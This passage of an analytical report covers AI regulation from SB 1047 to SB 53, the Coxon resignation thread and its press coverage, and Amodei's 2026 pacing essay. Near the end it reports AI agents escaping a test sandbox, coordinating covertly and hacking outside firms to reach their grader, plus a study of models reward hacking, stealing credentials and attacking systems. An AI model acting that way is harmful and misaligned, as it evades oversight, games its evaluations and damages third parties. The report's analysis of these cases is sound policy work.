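Musk, however, posted on 26 August that the decision was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill, citing the risk to the public (Fortune, 2024). His company was also training large models, so the bill would probably have applied to it. But he was also suing OpenAI, a rival that the bill would have burdened at least as much. One post is not enough to tell whether concern for the public or rivalry with OpenAI mattered more to him.

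Anthropic's position took longer to work out and is much better documented. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of an Assembly committee that it did not support the bill but would if the legislature made a long list of changes. Its main objection was to enforcement before any harm had occurred. Under the July version, the state could sue for large penalties if it thought a company's protocol was inadequate. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew what an adequate protocol was. Its own protocol was the first in the industry and less than a year old, and applying it to a single product launch had exposed many ambiguities.

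Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Developers would write their own protocols, and the state would intervene before a catastrophe only if a company had no protocol, lied about it or created an imminent catastrophic risk. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability, even if a customer, such as a terrorist, had caused it more directly. Anthropic argued that a laptop maker cannot stop a terrorist from using its machine to plan an attack, but an AI developer can train a model to refuse to help.

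The table compares the main requests in that letter with the bill that the legislature passed five weeks later.

| What Anthropic asked for | Did the final bill include it? |
|---|---|
| Limit enforcement before harm to missing or false protocols and imminent risks | Partly. Fines now required harm or an imminent threat, but the attorney general could still seek a court order against any violation |
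| Let courts weigh the quality of a company's protocol when judging its care | Yes |
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division, a new regulator | Yes, though some of its powers went to an existing agency, alongside a new Board of Frontier Models |
| Remove criminal penalties for perjury | Yes |
| Remove rules on uniform pricing of computing power and models | Yes |
| Remove identity checks on cloud customers | No |
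| Narrow the whistleblower protections and exclude contractors | No |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident, not 72 hours | No |
| Remove the catch-all clause from "critical harm" | No |

Anthropic had promised to support the bill only if it got all the changes it wanted. It got only some, so it was not committed to supporting or opposing it. On 21 August, the day OpenAI announced its opposition, Amodei wrote to Newsom but did not ask him to sign the bill. Anthropic now believed that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but was "not certain of this" (Anthropic, 2024). Amodei thought a company like his could manage the burden. He still worried that the attorney general could go to court before any harm occurred, and that the rules for auditors were ambiguous.

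Anthropic's critics can fairly say that it helped to remove one of the bill's strongest parts. The power to fine a careless company before a disaster may prevent one, while liability works only if the company fears a lawsuit enough. Saunders and Kokotajlo also disagreed with some of Anthropic's changes, though they compared its conduct favourably with OpenAI's. Wiener told KQED that he had made the amendments largely to improve the bill's chances with legislators and the governor, so Anthropic may not deserve all the credit or blame.

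### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by roughly three to one, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. His main objection, in his message to the state senate (Newsom, 2024), was that the bill selected models by cost and computation. He argued that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as large ones, in which case the law would give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill would hold large models to strict standards even when people used them for basic tasks. He wanted rules that considered where people used a system and what decisions it made.

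These reasons differed from the companies'. Newsom rejected the central argument of OpenAI's letter, writing that he disagreed with those who thought California had no role in addressing AI risks that touch on national security. He thought a California-only approach might well be justified, especially if Congress did nothing. He also agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

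The threshold probably does not fully explain the veto, since a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. He was under heavy pressure in 2024. Eight California Democrats in the US House of Representatives had asked him to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, had called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". The veto message mentions the danger of curtailing innovation only briefly.

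### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and other experts to recommend a policy for frontier models. Wiener based SB 53 on their report, which endorsed "trust but verify". The new bill dropped the duty of reasonable care, the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, the shutdown requirement, the yearly outside audit and the checks on cloud customers. It kept the published safety plan, incident reports to the state, protection for whistleblowers and a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

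Companies now had 15 days to report most incidents, the period Anthropic had asked for in 2024. Violations, which included a company breaking its own published plan, carried fines of up to $1 million each. Because of the law's revenue threshold, the start-ups that had protested in 2024 had much less to fear.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, welcoming its disclosure requirements and contrasting them with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's bill. This account is somewhat selective, because in August 2024 Amodei had named a strong incentive to make safety plans effective as one of three essential elements of a good law. He warned that with transparency alone, companies could publish very weak plans and face nothing worse than public disapproval. Under SB 53, companies can be penalized for breaking their plans, but a company with a weak plan can easily follow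 it.

Youth and safety campaigners sponsored the bill. According to an earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, two technology trade groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless amended. Meta called it a step in the right direction with room for improvement. OpenAI did not endorse it, and in August 2025 had asked Newsom to treat a developer as meeting California's requirements if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

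Liability probably explains much of the difference in reception. Senator Scott Wiener's office said in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* that SB 1047 codified commitments the largest companies had already made, and later said almost the same of SB 53. If both bills mostly required what companies did anyway, the obvious new cost in SB 1047 was possible liability for a disaster. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, which sponsored both bills, told The Markup that "liability is alien to tech". A company can estimate the cost of publishing a safety plan, but it has no good way to estimate damages for an unprecedented catastrophe.

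That explanation is hard to separate from others, because Wiener removed several other unpopular provisions at the same time. Dropping the shutdown rule and the customer checks would have pleased open-source developers and cloud companies regardless of liability. The governor's expert group also gave legislators a neutral source to cite. By 2025 the technology industry was also fighting state AI laws in Washington, where a victory would have been worth more than defeating one bill in Sacramento.

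### Federal pre-emption and campaign money

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without setting federal safety rules in their place. Amodei publicly opposed the moratorium as too blunt and called for a national transparency standard. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. In December President Trump issued an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. An executive order cannot override state laws by itself, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override them.

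In 2024 Kwon argued that national rules should replace a patchwork of state ones. In March 2025, after Trump had revoked the Biden order that Kwon had praised, OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Under that proposal, companies would have been exempt from state laws without becoming subject to any compulsory national rule.

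Both sides also began spending on elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that wants a single light national standard, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who with his wife gave $25 million that year. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored that state's frontier AI bill and was running for Congress. Meta put $20 million into a committee for California elections and later set aside $65 million for state races nationwide.

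On the other side, former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public First to support candidates who favour AI safeguards. They aimed to raise $50 million. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to the group's advocacy arm, Public First Action. That was a large gift for a single company but much less than the opposing donors had promised.

Only some of this money is evidence of whether companies mean what they say. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had opposed SB 1047 in a letter to Wiener and had never asked for strict rules, so its donations were consistent with its views. Brockman's donations are more awkward for OpenAI, whose chief executive had once asked for a licensing agency, but Brockman gave the money personally and the company did not. Anthropic spent its own money to support its stated position, which is stronger evidence than an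 essay, although a $20 million gift was small for a company of its size.

### Opposition to regulation, or to one bill?

A company can want regulation and still think a particular bill is badly drafted, so opposing one bill is weak evidence for the common charge that AI companies favour regulation only in the abstract. SB 1047 did have drafting problems, and critics with no frontier model to protect also disliked it.

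A company's other conduct is more informative. If it opposes a bill because of the drafting, it should be able to name the clauses it dislikes and propose better ones, and its opposition should soften when legislators adopt them. It should also support some other binding measure of comparable strength, especially at the level of government it says it prefers. A company that opposes any regulation will tend to find a new objection each time, or to support only measures that require nothing of it.

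OpenAI does poorly on this test. It proposed no amendments in its 2024 letter. Its argument there for federal regulation would have been persuasive if it had then pressed for binding federal rules, but in 2025 it asked for protection from state laws in exchange for voluntary cooperation, and Altman told Senator Cruz that requiring prior government approval would be disastrous. The best defence is that Altman had sincerely changed his mind about government since 2023. That would clear him of hypocrisy, but it would mean his call for licensing no longer described what OpenAI wanted.

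Google and Meta are harder to judge. Meta's objection about open models followed from how it distributes its own. Its leaders had not signed the extinction statement or asked for a licensing agency, so its opposition contradicted less of what they had said. Hassabis of Google DeepMind had signed the statement, but it did not commit him to any particular law.

Anthropic's record is much better. It sent seven pages of specific changes to SB 1047, became more favourable when Wiener made about half of them, endorsed the next bill and opposed the moratorium. A sceptic can answer that it fought SB 1047's toughest provisions and fully endorsed only the weaker law, which mostly required what Anthropic already did. Regulatory capture is another possible motive, though both California bills largely spared small firms.

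One passage in Amodei's August 2024 letter makes the sceptical reading less likely. He wrote that detailed, prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, once the industry had learned which safety practices worked. In June 2026, 22 months later, he asked for compulsory testing and a government power to block dangerous models, and Anthropic went on to draft a federal bill. Companies often say it is too early to regulate, but Anthropic gave a rough date and, at about that time, asked for more than SB 1047 would have imposed.

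## A researcher's resignation and the extinction headlines of September 2026

Between 2023 and 2025, most calls for controls came from company leaders speaking to legislators. In September 2026, a far larger audience heard about human extinction from Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and was little known outside the industry. Five days later, Amodei, Coxon's former chief executive, told CNN how far he agreed with him.

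### What Coxon wrote

Coxon published seven posts on X on the evening of Tuesday 8 September. He worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from enormous amounts of text. In the first post he wrote that he had spent three years doing this at OpenAI and Anthropic, that neither company was acting responsibly, and that both were "gambling with our lives".

He had spent most of those three years at OpenAI, where he still held equity. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had worked at Anthropic for four months, two months short of when any of his shares would have vested. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a software developer's account of the affair, mentions a report that he joined in July and critics who counted only six weeks. Coxon's own figure seems the most reliable, but by any of these counts he was new to Anthropic, and his job was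 not safety research.

In the third post, Coxon wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". This became his most quoted sentence. It is a claim about what other people believe, and he gave no probability anywhere in the thread. He added that the warning was not a marketing stunt, and that executives and senior researchers who sounded sensible in the press expressed fear in private.

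Coxon spent much of the rest arguing about why the companies carry on. He thought many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, in his view, but they believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that no private company should be starting by itself. He was hopeful about coordination. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, and he thought the incident had made pacing agreements between American laboratories more viable. He added that preventing a global race might also take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

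The 10% figure in the headlines came from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, which works on making AI systems behave as people intend. He replied the same evening that Coxon was correct, and wrote of AI killing all humans, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger considered the risk from existing models low, according to *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026), a report for the San Francisco news site SFist.

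Two more Anthropic researchers supported Coxon. Joe Benton called his account "broadly accurate". Samuel Marks, who leads work on supervising advanced models, wrote that concern tended to rise with seniority, and that existing methods could nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but could not reliably align them.

### How the thread spread

Coxon had planned some of the publicity. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, says Coxon had arranged an exclusive with the Wall Street Journal before posting the thread. According to paddo, the Journal's story appeared 18 minutes before the thread, and three accounts that specialise in AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. Both writers regard this as ordinary practice for someone leaving with a message. Lambert doubts that anyone involved, including Coxon, knew how far it would go.

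By the next morning, Axios had a story about "Anthropic insiders" and Fox Business had one about Hubinger's estimate. Within days, Coxon appeared on Anderson Cooper's CNN programme, spoke to CBS, and told Bret Baier of Fox News that there was "hard proof that we don't know how to control" very intelligent AI systems. He also told Ari Melber of MS NOW that it could be "lights out" for humanity.

Fortune (2026) reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. By 13 September, paddo counted 169 million views of the opening post, 790,000 likes and 164,000 reposts. Views can include the same person several times, but the post still drew far more of them than earlier resignation posts. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and his post drew about 6 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team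 in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", and his drew about a million.

The warnings were so similar that the message alone can't explain the difference. paddo attributes it to the replies, because Coxon's colleagues agreed with him in public, while earlier leavers had met with silence from theirs. This is probably part of the answer, but agreement among insiders was evidently not enough. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, had signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development, and nothing comparable followed.

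In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) thinks the audience had changed. Americans had turned against data centres during 2026, and by September polls found more than 70% opposed to having one nearby. Lambert points instead to the Hugging Face hack and AI's recent breakthroughs in mathematics, which had persuaded people outside the industry that AI might concern them. Neither writer can separate these causes, and Sharma's post doesn't fit either explanation well, because it appeared just as opinion on data centres was turning but before the hack.

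Luck may have mattered too. Lichtenberg draws on the "availability cascade", a concept from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which a belief seems more plausible the more often people hear it, whatever the evidence. Because a cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one, the 169 million views are not a reason to trust Coxon more or less than Sharma.

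### From statement to headline

A headline of a dozen words could not include everything in seven posts and several replies. The omissions mostly made the threat look larger, more certain or more official than the researchers had presented it.

The simplest change was to leave out who held the belief. Coxon had reported what developers think, but The National's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026) put the prediction in quotation marks as though it were his own. The distortion is small, since he plainly shares the fear. But a reporter can check whether developers believe the prediction by asking them, and has no way to check the prediction itself.

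Hubinger's number changed further as news outlets reported it. *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026), from Fox Business, kept both the figure and the time period. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* dropped the time period, and Maxwell's headline dropped "more than". The worst of the four was *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026), on a small site called Auton AI News.

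| Where the estimate appeared | Probability | Period | Credited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's post | More than 10% | Next decade | Himself, as a personal view |
| McGreevy, headline | More than 10% | Next decade | An Anthropic researcher |
| CBS News, headline | More than 10% | None | An Anthropic researcher |
| Maxwell, headline | 10% | Ten years | An Anthropic researcher |
| Chen, headline | 10% | By 2030 | Coxon |

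Chen's summary under the headline credits Hubinger correctly, so only people who read no further than the headline would have been given the wrong name. The change of date also matters. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, only about 4 percentage points would fall before the end of 2030, so the headline would have more than doubled the risk for the years it covered.

The press also turned personal estimates into "the odds". Axios used that phrase in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, which introduced p(doom) to a general audience and listed some well-known figures' estimates. Geoffrey Hinton had said 10% to 20%, Musk up to 20%, and Amodei 25%. The estimates are not directly comparable. Amodei's was the chance of things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Hinton's covered the next thirty years, which the writer Andrew Doyle mentions and Axios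 does not. Spread evenly, 20% over thirty years comes to about 7% per decade, so Hubinger was more pessimistic than Hinton even though their numbers overlap.

Axios explained that inside an AI lab, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. It then asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing, before takeoff, a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe. The analogy conveys well why people were alarmed, but it is a poor guide to the 10% figure, because there is no record of superintelligent systems comparable to Boeing's record of flights and crashes.

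Headlines dropped qualifications as well as dates. Maxwell's opening sentence included Hubinger's low rating of current models, but the headline did not. Welch's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026), for the entertainment site TheWrap, kept Coxon's "by the End of the Decade" in its full headline but not in the shorter title for browsers and search results. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) explained well below its headline that nobody was describing an imminent threat, only a technology that was improving faster than its makers expected and might soon improve itself.

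The word "insiders" in that headline shows how an employer's name lends weight to an employee's opinion. Marks had begun his post by saying he was writing in a personal capacity, not for Anthropic. The browser title of McGreevy's story calls Hubinger a "Senior Anthropic official" who "admits" the risk, which suggests that the company had been hiding a finding. Italiano (2026), in *Top Anthropic Researcher Quits Over AI Safety Fears*, called Coxon a top researcher after four months in the job. The computer scientist and author Cal Newport went furthest, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, by presenting the employees' warning as a threat from the company. Mentioning where these people work is reasonable, since that is why their opinions are interesting, but Anthropic's own statement to CBS only praised its safeguards.

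None of these headlines mentions Coxon's proposals for pacing agreements or a temporary ban. Forlini's (2026) Fortune article, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, was headlined with the claim that he "fails to answer the most essential question", namely what to do about the risk. He had given an answer, but a thin one that did not explain who would impose a ban, how anyone would verify it, or what ordinary readers could do.

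Coxon supplied some of the drama himself. In one television appearance he asked viewers to imagine a million drones suddenly activating around the world, and in an interview reported in CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill"* he compared AI development with the film Terminator. He was more restrained with Axios, saying that "the word doom is kind of silly". A few headlines also stayed close to the thread. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, used Coxon's main point, his accusation against the companies. These examples show how each change happens but not how common it was.

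### Why leaders had to answer an employee

AI company leaders were already voicing alarm before Coxon resigned. Axios reported that Altman and other senior people at OpenAI had days earlier described AI as entering a frightening phase, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for "extreme caution" that week. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon, who had been a junior employee, "much more than I disagree with him."

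One reason is that Coxon's thread, and the colleagues who confirmed it, moved attention to why the companies were still building. Leaders who warn of danger usually face doubts about whether the danger is real. A Fox News column carried by the Maryland radio station WFMD as *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee’s viral post* (2026) asked why Anthropic and OpenAI didn't "hit the brakes on their own". That question is much harder for a chief executive, who can't answer it with more evidence of risk.

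Coxon had also said that executives tone down their fears for the press. The claim was plausible, given what Marks wrote about senior staff, but executives could not easily refute it, because the evidence was in private conversations. It also gave the public reason to treat a calm statement as concealment and an alarming one as confirmation.

Readers also judged Amodei's proposal against Coxon's. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban, while Amodei wanted pacing without a halt to training or technical progress. paddo compared the two texts and concluded that Coxon and Amodei agreed on the diagnosis but differed on who should control the response. Without Coxon's thread, many readers would probably have compared Amodei's request with the absence of federal rules and found it quite demanding.

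Senator Ted Cruz, who in 2025 had led Altman to call government approval of AI models disastrous, described the thread as "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont was already working on a bill to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister, Darren Jones, called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on "out-of-control" model development. President Trump was asked whether he had concerns about AI and answered, "I don't have any."

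People were just as quick to suggest a commercial motive. Anthropic was weeks away from going public at a valuation that might reach $2 trillion, and Axios reported that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing. Coxon, who gave up his Anthropic shares, told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", though he still had a stake in the industry through his OpenAI holding. Lambert disagrees with Coxon about extinction but thinks he acted sincerely, and reports that well-established researchers who knew him supported him.

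### The press on its own coverage

Journalists soon criticised the coverage. The Fox News column called it a "tidal wave" and pointed out that reporters who normally cover politics or war had little idea how serious the threat was, given that the specialists could not agree. Gizmodo marvelled at the reaction to "not-at-all breaking news", since Coxon himself acknowledged that he had revealed no secrets. On 19 September, WNYC Studios' *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate*, an episode of the public radio programme On the Media, examined what its producers called a "feverish debate". Three days later, Linehan (2026) complained in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, an Irish Times media column, that the coverage "leaves us uncomfortably short on answers".

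The technology writer Karl Bode (2026) argued in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* that media funded by advertising profit from frightening stories. He said they gave a platform to young engineers with no expertise in how societies change, and left out corruption, deregulation and corporate power. He thinks automated hacking is a real danger, and so are companies that use AI to deny people health care or weaken organised labour. In his view, people and institutions cause these harms, and talk of doomsday hides the fact that American regulators no longer work.

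Bode's criticism of what the press left out is strong, because nobody in the headlines above proposes a rule or names an agency. His rebuttal of Coxon is weaker. He attacks the idea that software is about to gain human-level awareness and turn on people, but the thread does not mention awareness. Coxon was concerned about systems that can hack, persuade and acquire resources, and a system might do all of this without being conscious. Bode also dismisses the claim as coming from people without the credentials to make it, but Hinton has given a similar range.

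Lambert's objection, which doesn't depend on credentials, is that people use "existential risk" for both complete extinction and AI-caused disasters such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. He considers the chance of extinction too low to be worth discussing but thinks the disasters deserve debate. Because one term covers both, he argues, the extreme version reaches the public and the more tractable one gets lost. He also thinks that life inside the laboratories distorts people's judgement. He fears that opponents of safety work will now dismiss all of it as delusion.

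The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* gave the best reply. It conceded that Hubinger's figure was a personal estimate, not a measurement or a company forecast, and that many serious researchers give a far lower one, some close to zero. But it argued that the figure was newsworthy whether or not it was correct, because Hubinger's job was to solve the problem, his employer was helping to create it, and he was willing to give the figure under his own name. Axios' editors similarly published the warnings despite calling them "impossible to validate or appraise", because they thought members of Congress ought to know what AI's creators think.

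This defence works for stories about what developers believe. Hubinger did hold that view, Marks and Benton confirmed that colleagues shared it, and even Lambert accepts that a substantial group at the frontier laboratories does. The defence does not cover headlines that present the belief as a forecast, let alone those that give it the wrong date or author. Two or three more words, such as "researcher's personal estimate", would often have corrected the headline, and most of these headlines had room for them.

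### What AI news usually contains

Research on earlier coverage suggests that the fortnight's focus on human survival was not typical of how the press writes about AI. In *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), a study for the Reuters Institute at Oxford, J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen analysed 760 articles from eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. Nearly 60% were tied to an industry product, announcement or initiative. About a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

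That was four years before ChatGPT, but Nielsen returned to the research in 2024, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, and reached a similar conclusion. Industry sources still tended to lead the coverage, and journalists often took claims about what the technology could do, or might do in future, at face value. On this account, extinction headlines resemble coverage of product launches, since in both reporters pass on what people at AI companies say about the power of their own technology.

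News outlets in different countries also give priority to different AI risks, according to *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), in which Mowafak Allaham, Kimon Kieslich and Nicholas Diakopoulos compared news from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. Left-leaning and right-leaning American outlets stressed different risks too, and described them in politicised language. A week of mostly American headlines is therefore a poor guide to what people elsewhere were reading about AI.

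All three works predate September 2026, so they can't show whether Coxon's thread changed the normal mix of stories or only interrupted it. The public's shock at one resignation is a small clue that extinction had not dominated AI news in the preceding three years. Hinton had been warning of extinction since 2023, and Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had signed a statement about it, yet Axios described an online panic among millions of people discovering that researchers discuss the subject at all. Doyle was struck by how few had known.

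## Dario Amodei's call to slow frontier AI development, September 2026

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. It was his third request that year for stronger controls, and each went further than the one before, though the essay came four days after Jacob Coxon's thread and was easy to read as a reply to him. In January Amodei wanted companies to disclose their safety practices, in June he wanted government to be able to block dangerous models, and by September he wanted the whole industry to improve its models more slowly.

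### From disclosure to a power to block

On 26 January, Amodei set out his fears about "powerful AI" at length in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He defined this as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can. The title comes from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer says the one question she would ask an alien civilisation is how it survived its "technological adolescence" without destroying itself. Amodei imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase Quartz counted 12 times in the essay, and thought it might be only a year or two away.

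His request was mild by comparison. The technology news site SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted him as saying that "the right place to start is with transparency legislation", and California already had such a law, SB 53.

Amodei wanted disclosure first because the evidence would help legislators write stricter rules later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* argued that this would take too long. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and California did not pass even its light disclosure law until September 2025. If a stricter law took as long, it would arrive after the powerful AI that Amodei was expecting. Amodei argued that rules written too early become "safety theater". Transformer accepted that this can happen but thought his own timetable left no time to start with disclosure and write stricter rules later.

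By June, Amodei had largely conceded the point about timing. He compared Congress to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello, and wrote that the first government measures were "at least a year out of step" with AI's progress.

Amodei's main evidence that the risks had arrived was Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On 7 April the company revealed that this unreleased model had learned to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the news pushed the Trump administration into acting as the industry's gatekeeper. In June the government shut down another Anthropic model, Fable 5, three days after its launch, according to *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* by the Dutch blogger Vonk (2026). So Amodei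 was asking for a power that officials were already exercising in some form, and he wanted the law to set limits on it.

Some of his other requests that month were also new. Companies would have to protect their models' weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Either a federal agency or private organisations authorised and inspected by the government could do the testing.

In August, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI". The Department of Motor Vehicles is the state office where Americans get their driving licences, and it is known for bureaucracy. Kahn (2026), Fortune's AI editor, responded in the headline of *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

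Kahn is right about aircraft and medicines, but Amodei's essay gives Sacks some support. Amodei cited drug regulation as one model for AI, but later complained that drug regulators typically take seven to eight years to approve a treatment and warned that a flood of AI-designed medicines would overwhelm them. His explanation was that AI creates new dangers very quickly, whereas in medicine he worries more about delay. That may justify strict rules for AI, but it doesn't explain why an AI regulator would work faster than a drug regulator.

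The June essay did not call for a slowdown. Anthropic had raised that possibility on 4 June, in the blog post that disclosed how much of its code its models now write. Axios described the post as the first explicit call by a frontier laboratory for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism. Such a mechanism would only make a pause possible.

### The employees' letter of July

Employees of the leading companies made a similar request on 28 July, in a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that society "may need the option to buy time", a line highlighted by the software developer Reece (2026). They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development (quoted in DW11, 2026, *DW11's Shortform*). A limit on the pace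 of development is useless without a way to measure that pace and detect violations, and the signatories wanted work on this to begin before anyone needed it.

They also wrote that they were asking a government, not their own employers, because of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Axios compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by racing, whatever its rivals do, yet all of them might prefer that everyone slow down. Goodwill can't solve this, because a company that trusts its rivals and slows down still loses if one of them keeps racing.

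The list had 1,134 signatures on the first day, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) put the total at 1,324 by 2 August. The first day's list included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, although DW11 wrote on the forum LessWrong that no chief executive had signed.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. OpenAI's endorsement, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, put the need for pacing "at some point in the future". Less than seven weeks later, Altman agreed that the time for pacing had come.

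### Amodei's two reasons

Amodei gave two reasons in September for thinking that investment in safety was no longer enough. The first was recursive self-improvement, which he wrote was the main reason AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer. He thought that, if unchecked, it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

Outsiders can't easily test this claim, because most of the evidence comes from inside the companies. Vonk cites Anthropic's announcement in June that it was producing eight times as much code per quarter, but a company can write far more code without its models improving nearly as fast.

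The second reason was an incident at OpenAI. On 21 July the company disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed testing environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other developers. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated. By Vonk's account of their findings, about 1,200 agents had learned to communicate through a message board that nobody had intended them to use. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Without being asked, they were trying to break into the software that graded their work.

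Amodei called the agents a "fanatically devoted collective" that sacrificed its own members for the group. A more ordinary explanation is that companies train models by rewarding good scores, so a model can learn to cheat if a test has a loophole. Anthropic demonstrated this in a study that Vonk summarises. It deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments with known loopholes, and by the end the model was cheating in 40% of its attempts. In simulated tests, the model also broke out of its environment, stole login details and attacked other companies' systems to get an answer key.

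The more mundane explanation is not reassuring, because a system that hacks strangers to get a better score does the same damage as one with more ambitious goals. It also makes the problem harder to dismiss as OpenAI's alone. Amodei acknowledged that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. Vonk reports that Anthropic blamed them partly on its filtering of faulty training environments, which it called "reasonably diligent, but not well enough".

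Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Like Evan Hubinger's 10%, this was one well-informed person's estimate. The incident shows that agents will attack systems nobody told them to attack, but it is much weaker evidence of how soon they could overwhelm the internet's defences.

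### Why he thought a pause made little sense in 2023

Amodei explained why he thought the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 call for a pause made little sense at the time. He wrote that the question was always what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks, so he compared slowing down to study those risks to trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

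By 2026, researchers had models that misbehaved in ways they could examine. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two of this work, before models reached critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the risk of serious failure. Some of the time could go to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which he compared to a brain scan. He admitted that researchers still understood only a tiny fraction of what they saw, but thought a focused effort could improve their understanding a great deal in one to two years.

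This is a good argument about laboratory research, but it's less convincing about government. Officials can recruit testers and work out inspection arrangements before they have a dangerous model to inspect. Amodei had complained in June about how many years Congress can take to act. Extra time in 2023 might have taught researchers little about deceptive models and still given governments a useful start. He could reply that nobody knew then which risks to legislate for, which is why he preferred disclosure rules in those years. But that is a reason to be careful about what a law contains, and it doesn't show that the time would have been wasted.

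### The three steps

Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order. The table shows where each step stood on the day he published.

| Step | Who would act | What it would involve | Status on 12 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Each frontier company | Outside assessors with employee-like access, who check safety practices and report incidents | Anthropic committed to it alone and asked governments to require it of others |
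| Democratic coordination | Frontier companies in democratic countries | Common safety standards, and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | A proposal, parts of which needed the government's legal help |
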